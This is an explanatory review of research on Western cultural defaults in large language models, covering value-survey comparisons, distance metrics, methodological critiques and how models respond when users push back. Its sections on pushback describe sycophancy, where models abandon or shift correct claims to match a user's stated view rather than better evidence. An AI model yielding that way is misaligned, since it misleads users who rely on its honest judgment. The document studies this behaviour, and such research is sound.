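# Western defaults in large language models, and what happens when users push back

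## What a Western default is, and what counts as pushback

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Many of the questions people ask it have no single right answer, such as how to divide the housework, whether euthanasia is ever justifiable, or how to tell one's parents about a marriage they will dislike. Researchers have often found that when the user does not say whose values should count, the model's answer is closer to the values, positions or examples common in Western countries than to those common elsewhere, and this tendency is the model's Western default.

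The evidence for such a tilt is strong, but the tilt is uneven. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones. Both groups answered more like American people than like Chinese people. The tilt shrinks, vanishes or reverses on other topics and measures. Pushback from a user often changes what a model says, but how much varies greatly between models and topics. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models. The share of replies that abandoned the original claim ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

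### Why a model needs some default

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. A training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given the line "What is the legal drinking age?", it may continue with another quiz question. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using example answers, ratings of which reply is better, or written principles. Either stage can shape the model's defaults.

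Neither stage can avoid setting a default, because ordinary questions leave so much out. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends. They asked in 12 languages and never named a country. The language of a question narrows down the possible countries but rarely to one. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. A model could list several answers or ask where the user lives, and sometimes it should. But nearly every question carries some unstated assumption, and an assistant that asked about each one would be close to useless.

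So some default is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to be American. In the languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence because some countries share the American answer. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4. Most often the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unasked, but in 6.5% of responses the American answer replaced the local one.

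### Four things "Western" can mean

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines Western bias as a default to Western values, norms, entities and practices. This definition covers both a belief about divorce and the choice of a sandwich as a typical lunch. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on how model outputs vary, Dhingra (2026) separates cultural knowledge from values and politics. This separation is more useful because a model can be Western in one sense and not in another.

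The most familiar sense of "Western default" concerns cultural values, such as individualism and secularism. In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Barkin (2026) describes an AI system that gave advice in faultless Indonesian but with American assumptions about family: put your own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who do not respect your boundaries.

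Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models favour harmony. This need not contradict Haslett and colleagues, because a Chinese model can rank harmony higher than an American model does and still be closer to Americans overall. On one of Haslett and colleagues' two questionnaires, the Chinese models did show a slightly weaker American tilt. The tilt also varies by subject. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce with and without a named culture. For time and death, those produced without one were closer to the American metaphors than to those of some other cultures, but for success and freedom they were sometimes closer to those of a non-American culture. Models' personal advice tilts toward individualism on average, but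 *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found the reverse for Japan.

A model's leaning in party politics is a separate matter from its Western defaults, because Westerners disagree about taxes, immigration and abortion. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with the parties of the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The models' positions were much closer to those of left-wing, green and social-democratic parties than to those of conservative and far-right ones. Conservative voters in these countries are also Western, so a model with this leaning has positions that many Westerners reject.

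A model with Western values does not necessarily favour Western states. One of the Chinese models that answered like Americans came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, but *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that the post-trained Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred China when asked to compare it with the United States, France or Australia. American models can also disagree with the US government. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had three American models and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. On the twenty-first-century resolutions, all four models' positions were farther from that of the United States than from that of any other permanent member of the Security Council. But naming a government can also affect a model's answers. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that the same three American models rated a policy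 lower when China or Russia endorsed it than when the United States or the European Union did.

A model's defaults also include the countries it picks as examples. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked eight models 1,320 open questions, such as what values shape family life, in each of 24 languages, and told them to choose the place themselves. Most answers named a country where the language of the question is official. In the rest, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Google's Gemini named the two countries equally often. A model that gives American advice about family can still pick Japan when asked to describe family life.

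A view can also dominate a model's training text without being the majority view of any Western public, because the people who write most are not representative of voters. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, cite earlier evidence that model opinions over-represent left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on a Swiss voter questionnaire and found them closest to the Social Democrats and the Greens, who together win well under half of the Swiss vote. The same models were more centrist on actual referendum questions.

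Something similar may explain the United Nations result. Chupilkin suggests that how states act can differ from the principles common in the training text. In 2020 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against it. All four models supported the resolution, as many Americans presumably would.

### WEIRD societies and the World Values Survey

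Much of the research uses an acronym from psychology, WEIRD, for societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Psychologists adopted it because these societies supply most of their research subjects, and many people argue that they also supply too much of the training data for language models. WEIRD is narrower than "rich" or "modern" because it excludes countries like Japan, which meets every criterion except being Western.

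Distance from WEIRD values can also have drawbacks. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five older models. The less WEIRD ones gave more culturally varied answers but were also 2% to 4% more likely to produce output that conflicted with human rights principles. For example, some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is.

They used the World Values Survey (WVS), as many other studies do. It has surveyed people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Its seventh wave has 290 items. In one block, respondents rate 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In that wave, 2,808 people in China and 2,357 in the United States answered the block. Researchers can give a model the same items and measure how closely its pattern of answers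 resembles that of each population.

The other common method places the model on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which Nguyen and Ahmad rebuilt for 88 countries. The map uses ten questions from a merger of the WVS and its European counterpart. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two indices of priorities. Principal component analysis of each country's average answers finds the two weighted combinations of the ten that spread the countries farthest apart. One axis runs from survival (economic and physical security come first) to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Applying the same weights to the model's answers gives its position among the countries. Ten of the twelve models Nguyen and Ahmad tested gave enough answers to place, and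 all ten fell in the self-expressive half, though changing only the tone of the prompt could shift a model by as much as the distance between some countries.

The WVS gives evidence about cultural values, but a model's position on the map reveals little about how the model would treat a Chinese trade proposal or in which country it would set an example about a wedding.

### Kinds of pushback and kinds of response

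Pushback is any user message that disputes the model's answer. Its forms differ in what they add beyond the disagreement itself. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes, and the model replies that the choice is the user's alone. The user might simply disagree, saying "I don't think that's right." They might give an argument, such as that leaving would shift the parents' care onto a sister who never agreed to it. They might offer new evidence, such as that their father had a stroke last month. Or they might appeal to their own culture, saying that where they come from, families decide such things together.

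Experiments cover these forms unevenly. Alnasser and colleagues used six types of challenge, which questioned a claim's truth, its grounds, its fit with established knowledge, the model's competence, the model's right to advise, and the potential for harm. Their examples ("That's baseless", "You're not qualified to advise on this") are mostly bare disagreement, and none of the six types appeals to the user's culture. When studies do include evidence, it is often invented. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes four tiers of rebuttal, from a simple one to one with a citation, for which a language model fabricated the supporting material.

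Even when users simply disagree, small differences in wording affect how often models change their answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) followed models' verdicts on short moral stories with a single line from the user. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, while others disputed the model's verdict without offering another. A fairly confident opposite opinion raised the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini changed its verdict by 38 percentage points, but a mild dispute raised it by only 5. For Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, so a claim that one model "gives in" more than another means little unless it specifies what the user said.

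A model can respond to pushback by yielding, holding its position, or becoming firmer than before (entrenchment). Yielding comes in degrees. In the replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected, the models kept the original claim in 65% of cases, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. These categories are hard to separate, and two human coders agreed on the outcome only 69% of the time. An apology is a poor guide to whether a model has yielded. A third of the replies contained one, and 59% of those replies kept the original claim.

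Whether a model keeps its position can depend on how many others disagree. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the more capable models kept theirs until the opposition was unanimous. Pushback can also make a model more committed to its original position. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found this in a Qwen model given sweeping counter-claims on some health topics, including stretching, even when the claims came with strong evidence.

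### When a model should yield

The bad kind of yielding is usually called sycophancy, though Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a fragmented construct. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to favor responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts with the user's signals, from social sycophancy, such as excessive praise, which may not change its judgment. Substantive sycophancy means moving toward a user's view because the user holds it rather than because of better reasons or evidence.

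A good reason should change a model's answer, so the second half of that definition matters. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only when the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the model's reasoning gets worse as a result. A revision based on new evidence can meet the first two conditions but not the third.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FIGS*. A team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that the missed deadline does not show intent. If the lead answers "I need you to take my side", the model should keep its view. If the lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotage, the model should change its view, and refusing to do so is also a failure.

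A low rate of yielding may therefore not be a strength. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared two Anthropic models on factual questions. Opus 5 adopted an answer the user suggested 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Much of Opus's apparent independence was a reluctance to change its answer for anyone. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though the suggestion corrected a wrong first answer on half of the questions.

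Researchers also disagree about how to score a change of answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* scores it by outcome, calling a move from a right answer to a wrong one regressive and the reverse progressive. Shapira and colleagues score it by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion sometimes turns out to be true. Their standard seems better for contested values, where there is usually no answer key. It also seems better for the fabricated citations, since a model that accepts an invented source for a true claim is right only by luck.

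Appeals to culture are harder to classify than the team lead's demand. A user who says that their family decides together has supplied a perspective that the original question left out, and a model that changes its advice in response has corrected a default. If the same user says that everyone at home knows a certain herb cures diabetes, the claim is evidence of what people there believe, but not that the herb works. Moral questions fall between these cases, because people disagree about whether a culture's view of right and wrong counts as evidence.

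## What value surveys show, and how far they can be trusted

Most of the evidence for a Western default comes from comparing models' answers with people's answers to questionnaires such as the World Values Survey. Several teams using different surveys and models have found roughly the same pattern, with the models' answers closest to those of people in rich Western countries and farthest from those of people in poorer and Muslim-majority ones. The finer details are less certain, because a model's answers can change when a researcher merely reverses the order of the options.

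### From answers to a distance

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set out a procedure that later studies have built on. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the WVS, and called the collection GlobalOpinionQA. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. (Researchers who cannot see these probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers.) For each country they recorded the share of respondents who chose each option. Every question then has one distribution for the model and one for the country. The similarity between model m and country c is an average over all n questions:

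S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − D(Pm, Pc)]

Pm and Pc are the two distributions for a question, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. This distance is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. With two options, entropy is 0 when everyone picks the same one and 1 when people split evenly. D squared is the entropy of the two distributions' average minus the mean of their individual entropies. D ranges from 0 for identical distributions (a similarity of 1) to 1 for distributions with no overlap (a similarity of 0).

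One of the questions is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If we assume, to keep the arithmetic short, that all the remaining answers went to democracy, the model's entropy is 0.103 and the Americans' is 0.978. Averaging the two distributions gives 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy, with an entropy of 0.747. So D is the square root of 0.747 − (0.103 + 0.978)/2, or 0.45, and the similarity to Americans is 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. The same steps give a similarity of 0.22 for Russians.

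The model is closer to the Americans here, but it does not answer much like them. Two in five Americans chose the economy, which the model would almost never choose. Post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one option, while the answers of a national population are rarely so concentrated. The similarity score for such a model therefore depends mostly on how many people in a country share its most probable answer.

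The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" gets the same score, zero, as one that always answers "strongly disagree". For this reason, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It treats "agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is.

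### The first global comparisons

Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and with ratings mostly from North Americans. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. That similarity is an average across questions, and on some of them the model resembled neither Americans nor Russians. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model favoured "depends on the situation" and gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. About 31% of Americans and about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable".

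*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a Harvard study, treated OpenAI's GPT as one more country in the WVS. It sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers resembled a nation's less as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

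GPT's answers were closest to those of Western countries, but they still differed from an ordinary American's. When Atari and colleagues reduced the data to its main dimensions, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth, away from every human population.

They found a similar tilt in a task that involves no opinions. Given three words such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair the two in the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair the two that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the team had since repeated the survey analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged.

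The third early study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), used the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to place five OpenAI models on it, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. It then measured the straight-line distance from each model's point to those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Jordan was also the farthest country from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. All five models leaned toward self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. Their positions varied much more on the other axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

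To get answers, Tao and colleagues told the models to respond as "an average human being", a typical person, a world citizen and so on. They averaged the results over ten such wordings for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could do this. Accurate answers would presumably land near the middle of the map. GPT-4o's landed beside Finland, which suggests that it portrays the average human as Western, though this is slightly different from having Western values of its own.

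Later comparisons mostly show the same pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu) compared seven models with public opinion in 64 countries. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary, the models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data and also found the closest match in WEIRD countries. But *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues) found that models also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well.

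Researchers have not settled which of the "WEIRD" traits best predicts how closely a model matches a country. In Atari and colleagues' data, a country's income per person correlated with its similarity to GPT at 0.85, at least as strongly as cultural distance from the United States did. Zhou and colleagues ranked countries on each of the five WEIRD traits and compared those rankings with how closely each model matched the countries. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.42 for democracy, 0.28 for being Western and 0.17 for income. The two kinds of correlation are not directly comparable, but income is among the strongest predictors in one study and among the weakest in the other.

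### Differences within Europe

A model whose answers are close to Western national averages may not represent the views of Westerners in general. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found that the gap between the models they tested and American demographic groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models reflected the opinions of widowed people and people over 65 especially poorly.

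*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), from a team at Ghent University, extends the test to Europe using the European Social Survey, whose eleventh wave covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers put 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, counting one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered every question 20 times, in English, and the researchers used its most common answer. A person's alignment with a model on a question is 1 minus the gap between their answers as a fraction of the number of options. Scoring each respondent separately allows comparisons by education or religion as well as by country.

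Swedes had the highest average alignment and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or about one step per question on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged over all the questions. Both countries are in the European Union, and Zhou and colleagues count all EU members as Western, so the gap lies within what much of this research calls the West. Scandinavia and central Europe generally scored high, and some Balkan and Baltic countries scored low.

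Gaps between social groups were smaller. Alignment rose with education, with a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and people with a doctorate. It also rose with income, and was 0.039 higher for people who felt financially comfortable than for those who felt the most strain. Alignment was lower for religious people than for non-religious people. Among religious groups, it was highest for Protestants and lowest for Muslims, about 0.05 apart. Alignment was also higher for people living on farms or in the countryside than for people in cities, and above average for people who spent little or no time online, which doesn't fit the picture of a model that agrees with urban professionals.

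Sweden's larger share of educated, secular and comfortable people appears to explain little of its lead. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to match the social make-up of the whole sample, the differences between countries barely shrank. Country alone predicted between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and those characteristics combined predicted between 28% and 43%, so most of the variation is between people whom the survey's categories do not tell apart.

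How much country matters also depends on what one means by values. Twenty-one of the questions, based on a standard psychological theory of basic values, describe a fictional person's traits or priorities and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. On these questions alone, country explained much less for most of the models. National differences were larger on the full set, which also asks about topics such as trust in institutions, climate change and European unification. For most of these models, the closer match with Sweden than with Bulgaria is therefore probably due more to opinions on public issues than to basic priorities in life.

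A model can score high on alignment without sharing people's views, because an answer at the midpoint of the scale is never very far from anyone's. Average alignment ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models, a wider gap than the one between Sweden and Bulgaria. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the midpoint.

### Whether less Western is better

Moving a model away from a default that favours some populations may not improve it. Zhou and colleagues found that less WEIRD models more often conflicted with human rights. On one question, GPT-3.5 answered that it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Few people, presumably including many Tajik women, would want a model to move toward the Tajik average on this question. A survey average describes what people in a country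 said, so a model that matches it may still be giving a bad answer.

However, the results are weak evidence of a general trade-off between cultural variety and human rights. Zhou and colleagues had three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) judge whether each survey answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted a violation when at least two agreed. The violation rates were 11.9% for GPT-4, 13.9% for GPT-3.5, 14.0% for Qwen, 14.7% for Llama-3 and 15.6% for BLOOM. They describe GPT-3.5 as the most WEIRD of the five overall and Qwen as one of the two least WEIRD, yet the two had nearly the same rate. Llama-3 was more WEIRD than Qwen but had a higher rate. Much of the reported difference of 2 to 4 points comes from GPT-4's low rate, and GPT-4 was also one of the judges.

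The results also depend on the choice of charter. GPT-3.5 had the highest violation rate of any model under the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, at 16.7%, compared with 14.2% for BLOOM and 13.7% for Qwen. Under the Arab charter, BLOOM did better than GPT-3.5 and Qwen did worse. The judges agreed with human classifications on about 91% of a sample of 150 answers, and most of their errors fell on cases where the human annotators had also disagreed, such as whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference.

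So a less Western model is not always better, but these five models do not show that it is generally worse. A developer who wanted a model to reflect more cultures could still require it to give a single answer on wife-beating. Questions such as how much authority parents should have are harder, because populations differ on them and human rights charters allow a wide range of answers.

### Reversed scales and forced choices

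All of these results depend on the assumption that a model's answers reveal something fairly stable about it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, all with four-point scales, and changed only the presentation. In one version the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important", and in another they ran in reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option.

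Both changes shifted every model's answers without altering what the question means. Khan and colleagues compared these shifts with the differences between people in 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shifts from formatting were often larger. Listing the options in the other order could therefore lead a researcher to match the same model to a different part of the world.

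They also found that a model's match with a culture on a few topics poorly predicts its match on others. When they grouped models and countries using only some of the standard dimensions of culture, such as individualism or acceptance of hierarchy, the groupings were nearly random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included. This is a problem for any study that relies on only a few questions. The cultural map uses ten, and its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to them.

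Another objection is that a survey forces a choice the model might never make in conversation. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that a model that would tell a real user it has no opinion must still pick an option, which the researcher then records as its preference. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write out its answer on unmarried sex, it chose "depends on the situation" but added that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgments, and the survey score records only the choice.

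Survey results can depend on whether models are forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten people in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and reported that the models place different values on lives in different countries. When Khan and colleagues added an option for indifference, the main findings no longer held. The Ghent team allowed refusals, and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 21% of the time, compared with about 1% for DeepSeek V4. To keep the comparison fair, the team dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, so the scores may leave out some of the sharpest disagreements.

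*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir and colleagues, 2025) compared closed questions with open-ended ones. According to Nogueira and colleagues' summary, multiple-choice tests systematically underestimated how well models align with cultures, and reordering the options made the results unstable. If this holds widely, part of the measured distance between models and a country such as Jordan comes from the multiple-choice format, because a model might write sensibly about Jordanian family life and still choose an answer more typical of Finland.

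The human survey data also has problems. Wightman and colleagues note that current models have probably seen both the WVS questions and the published results. They also cite an earlier warning by Alemán and Woods that the survey's measures of values do not compare well across countries outside the rich, post-industrial democracies. Models seem to be most distant from respondents outside those democracies.

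### Which findings survive

The broad pattern holds up fairly well against these objections. Models' answers have repeatedly been close to those of people in rich democracies and far from those of people in countries such as Jordan, Libya, Pakistan and Ethiopia, across different surveys, several ways of measuring distance, and models from several companies. Random effects of formatting would push a model toward different countries in different studies. Tao and colleagues found no systematic effect of their ten wordings, and Vicario and colleagues found the pattern across languages. The word-pairing task is useful here because it has no scale to reverse.

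A bias shared by all closed questions, such as a possible tendency to pick middle options, would be harder to rule out because it could push every study in the same direction. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries sat close together, near the middle of almost every scale. This would make the models look more accurate for countries whose real answers are also moderate. Wightman and colleagues checked for this by scoring an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. They concluded that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain their main results, though it could explain part of the pattern for Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

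The Ghent findings are otherwise more open to doubt than the global ones. The gaps are smaller, and the team used only one wording and one language, so nobody knows how much reversing the scale would change the results. In their favour, the models mostly ranked the countries and social groups similarly, even though their overall scores differed widely. The results for education and income also fit what the work of Santurkar and colleagues suggested, that national averages hide people whom the models represent poorly.

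These surveys cannot establish which single country a model is closest to. GPT-4o was closest to Finland on the map, GPT-4 was closest to Australia, and the model that Atari and colleagues tested was closest to the United States and Uruguay. These differences could come from the model, the questions or the order of the options, and the studies cannot separate these causes. The same is true of small differences between models, including most of those in Zhou and colleagues' human rights results.

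The evidence is also mixed on whether a model can give another country's answers when asked. Tao and colleagues repeated their test with cultural prompting, telling each model that it was a person born and living in a particular country. This brought the answers closer to the real ones for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about the distance between its default answers and Uruguay's. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which the model had matched almost perfectly without cultural prompting.

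Those percentages count a country as improved however small the gain, and they rest on ten questions. Khan and colleagues used many more and found that prompting for a cultural perspective produced erratic answers unlike those of any human population, even with optimized prompts. One reason may be that such prompts can elicit stereotypes. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer the question about unmarried sex, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, though only 31% of Russians hold that view. The model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, though 42% of Russians had chosen it. Without the mention of Russia, the model had favored a view that few Russians hold. Across all the questions in that study, naming Russia did make the answers more similar to Russians' answers.

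## Western assumptions in advice, examples and writing help

The Western default seen in chatbots' questionnaire answers also appears in more common uses, such as advice, examples and writing help, but it depends on the task. Advice about marriage leans strongly toward individual choice, and an autocomplete tool suggested Christmas to Indians writing about their favourite festival. Yet models that have to pick a country as an example often choose Japan.

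### Advice on personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave users from ten countries. It collected 840 answers to ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In others, a family presses the user to marry someone the user feels nothing for, an eldest child has to choose between a job abroad and ageing parents, and an employee is certain that a manager's decision will do harm.

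Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit averaged their ratings and subtracted a score for the country's population, taken from the World Values Survey and rescaled to the same range. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the survey score. In the audit's example, advice to an Indian woman about her career scores 3.9 and the Indian survey score is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82.

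The average gap was +0.76. It was about twice as large for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) as for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan.

The gap also varied by topic. It was +1.85 for the wife's career, +1.78 for the arranged marriage and +1.44 for the unhappy marriage. For the employee who disagreed with a manager, it was −0.26, the only clearly negative result. The models tended to advise caution in that case, even though the user was sure of being right. The audit attributes this to the professional advice in training data, which usually tells employees to work within the hierarchy.

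### What the gap measures

These gaps are much less informative than they look. An advice score is a judge's impression of a text, while a survey score is a national average of answers to a different question. Both run from 1 to 5, but there is no reason to assume that a 2 means the same on both scales. Survey answers also may not predict what advice a person wants. For example, someone who trusts the authorities and goes to religious services every week may still want to hear that she can keep her job.

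The advice scores are also noisy. The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.575, so one judge's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. No person rated the answers, and the judges may share the biases of the models they rated.

The survey scores have a worse problem, because they don't seem to match the audit's stated method of rescaling answers between the two ends of each question's answer scale. Germany scores exactly 5.00 on one question, which would require every German respondent to have chosen the same extreme answer. On question 71, the audit gives Americans a score of 4.10, but the raw counts in the World Values Survey (2024) give about 3.6. The scores look more like they were rescaled between the lowest and highest countries, which on question 71 are China at 1.00 and Mexico at 5.00.

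If so, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the comparison, and the results for Nigeria and Japan are close to inevitable. Japan's survey score is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice could score as more individualist than Japan. Nigeria's score on those four is 1.00 or 1.09, so almost any advice would score as more individualist than Nigeria.

Four of the five survey questions also seem to be the wrong ones. In the World Values Survey (2023), the question the audit cites for gender roles (question 75) is about confidence in universities, the one for authority (71) is about confidence in the government, and the one for obedience (31) is about whether men make better business executives. For divorce the audit cites question 45, but the survey asks whether divorce is justifiable in question 185. The audit may have mislabelled the right data, but if the question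 numbers are correct, it compared advice on a wife's career with Indians' confidence in universities. The worked example is also doubtful, because it uses India's overall score of 2.08, while the audit's detailed table gives 1.00 for this dilemma, which would make the gap +2.90.

Readers can use the audit's tables to separate the advice from the survey scores. The figures here are averages over the ten dilemmas, rounded to one decimal place.

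| Country | Advice score | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

The models gave Nigerians and Japanese similar advice, and nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from the survey scores. The Japanese reversal is therefore poor evidence of a stereotype. The gaps for Germany and the United States are close to the overall average, so by this measure the models are more individualist than Westerners too. In the audit's own figures, Russia, China and Brazil have larger gaps than India, although the audit names Nigeria and India as having the largest.

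The advice scores are more useful by themselves. They averaged about 4 for most countries, which is clearly on the individualist side, but 3.0 for India, which is balanced on the judges' scale. Comparisons between topics are also fairly reliable. Advice on the wife's career averaged about 4.3 and advice on the manager about 3.1, so the models were much more individualist about marriage than about the workplace, where they were roughly even-handed rather than deferential.

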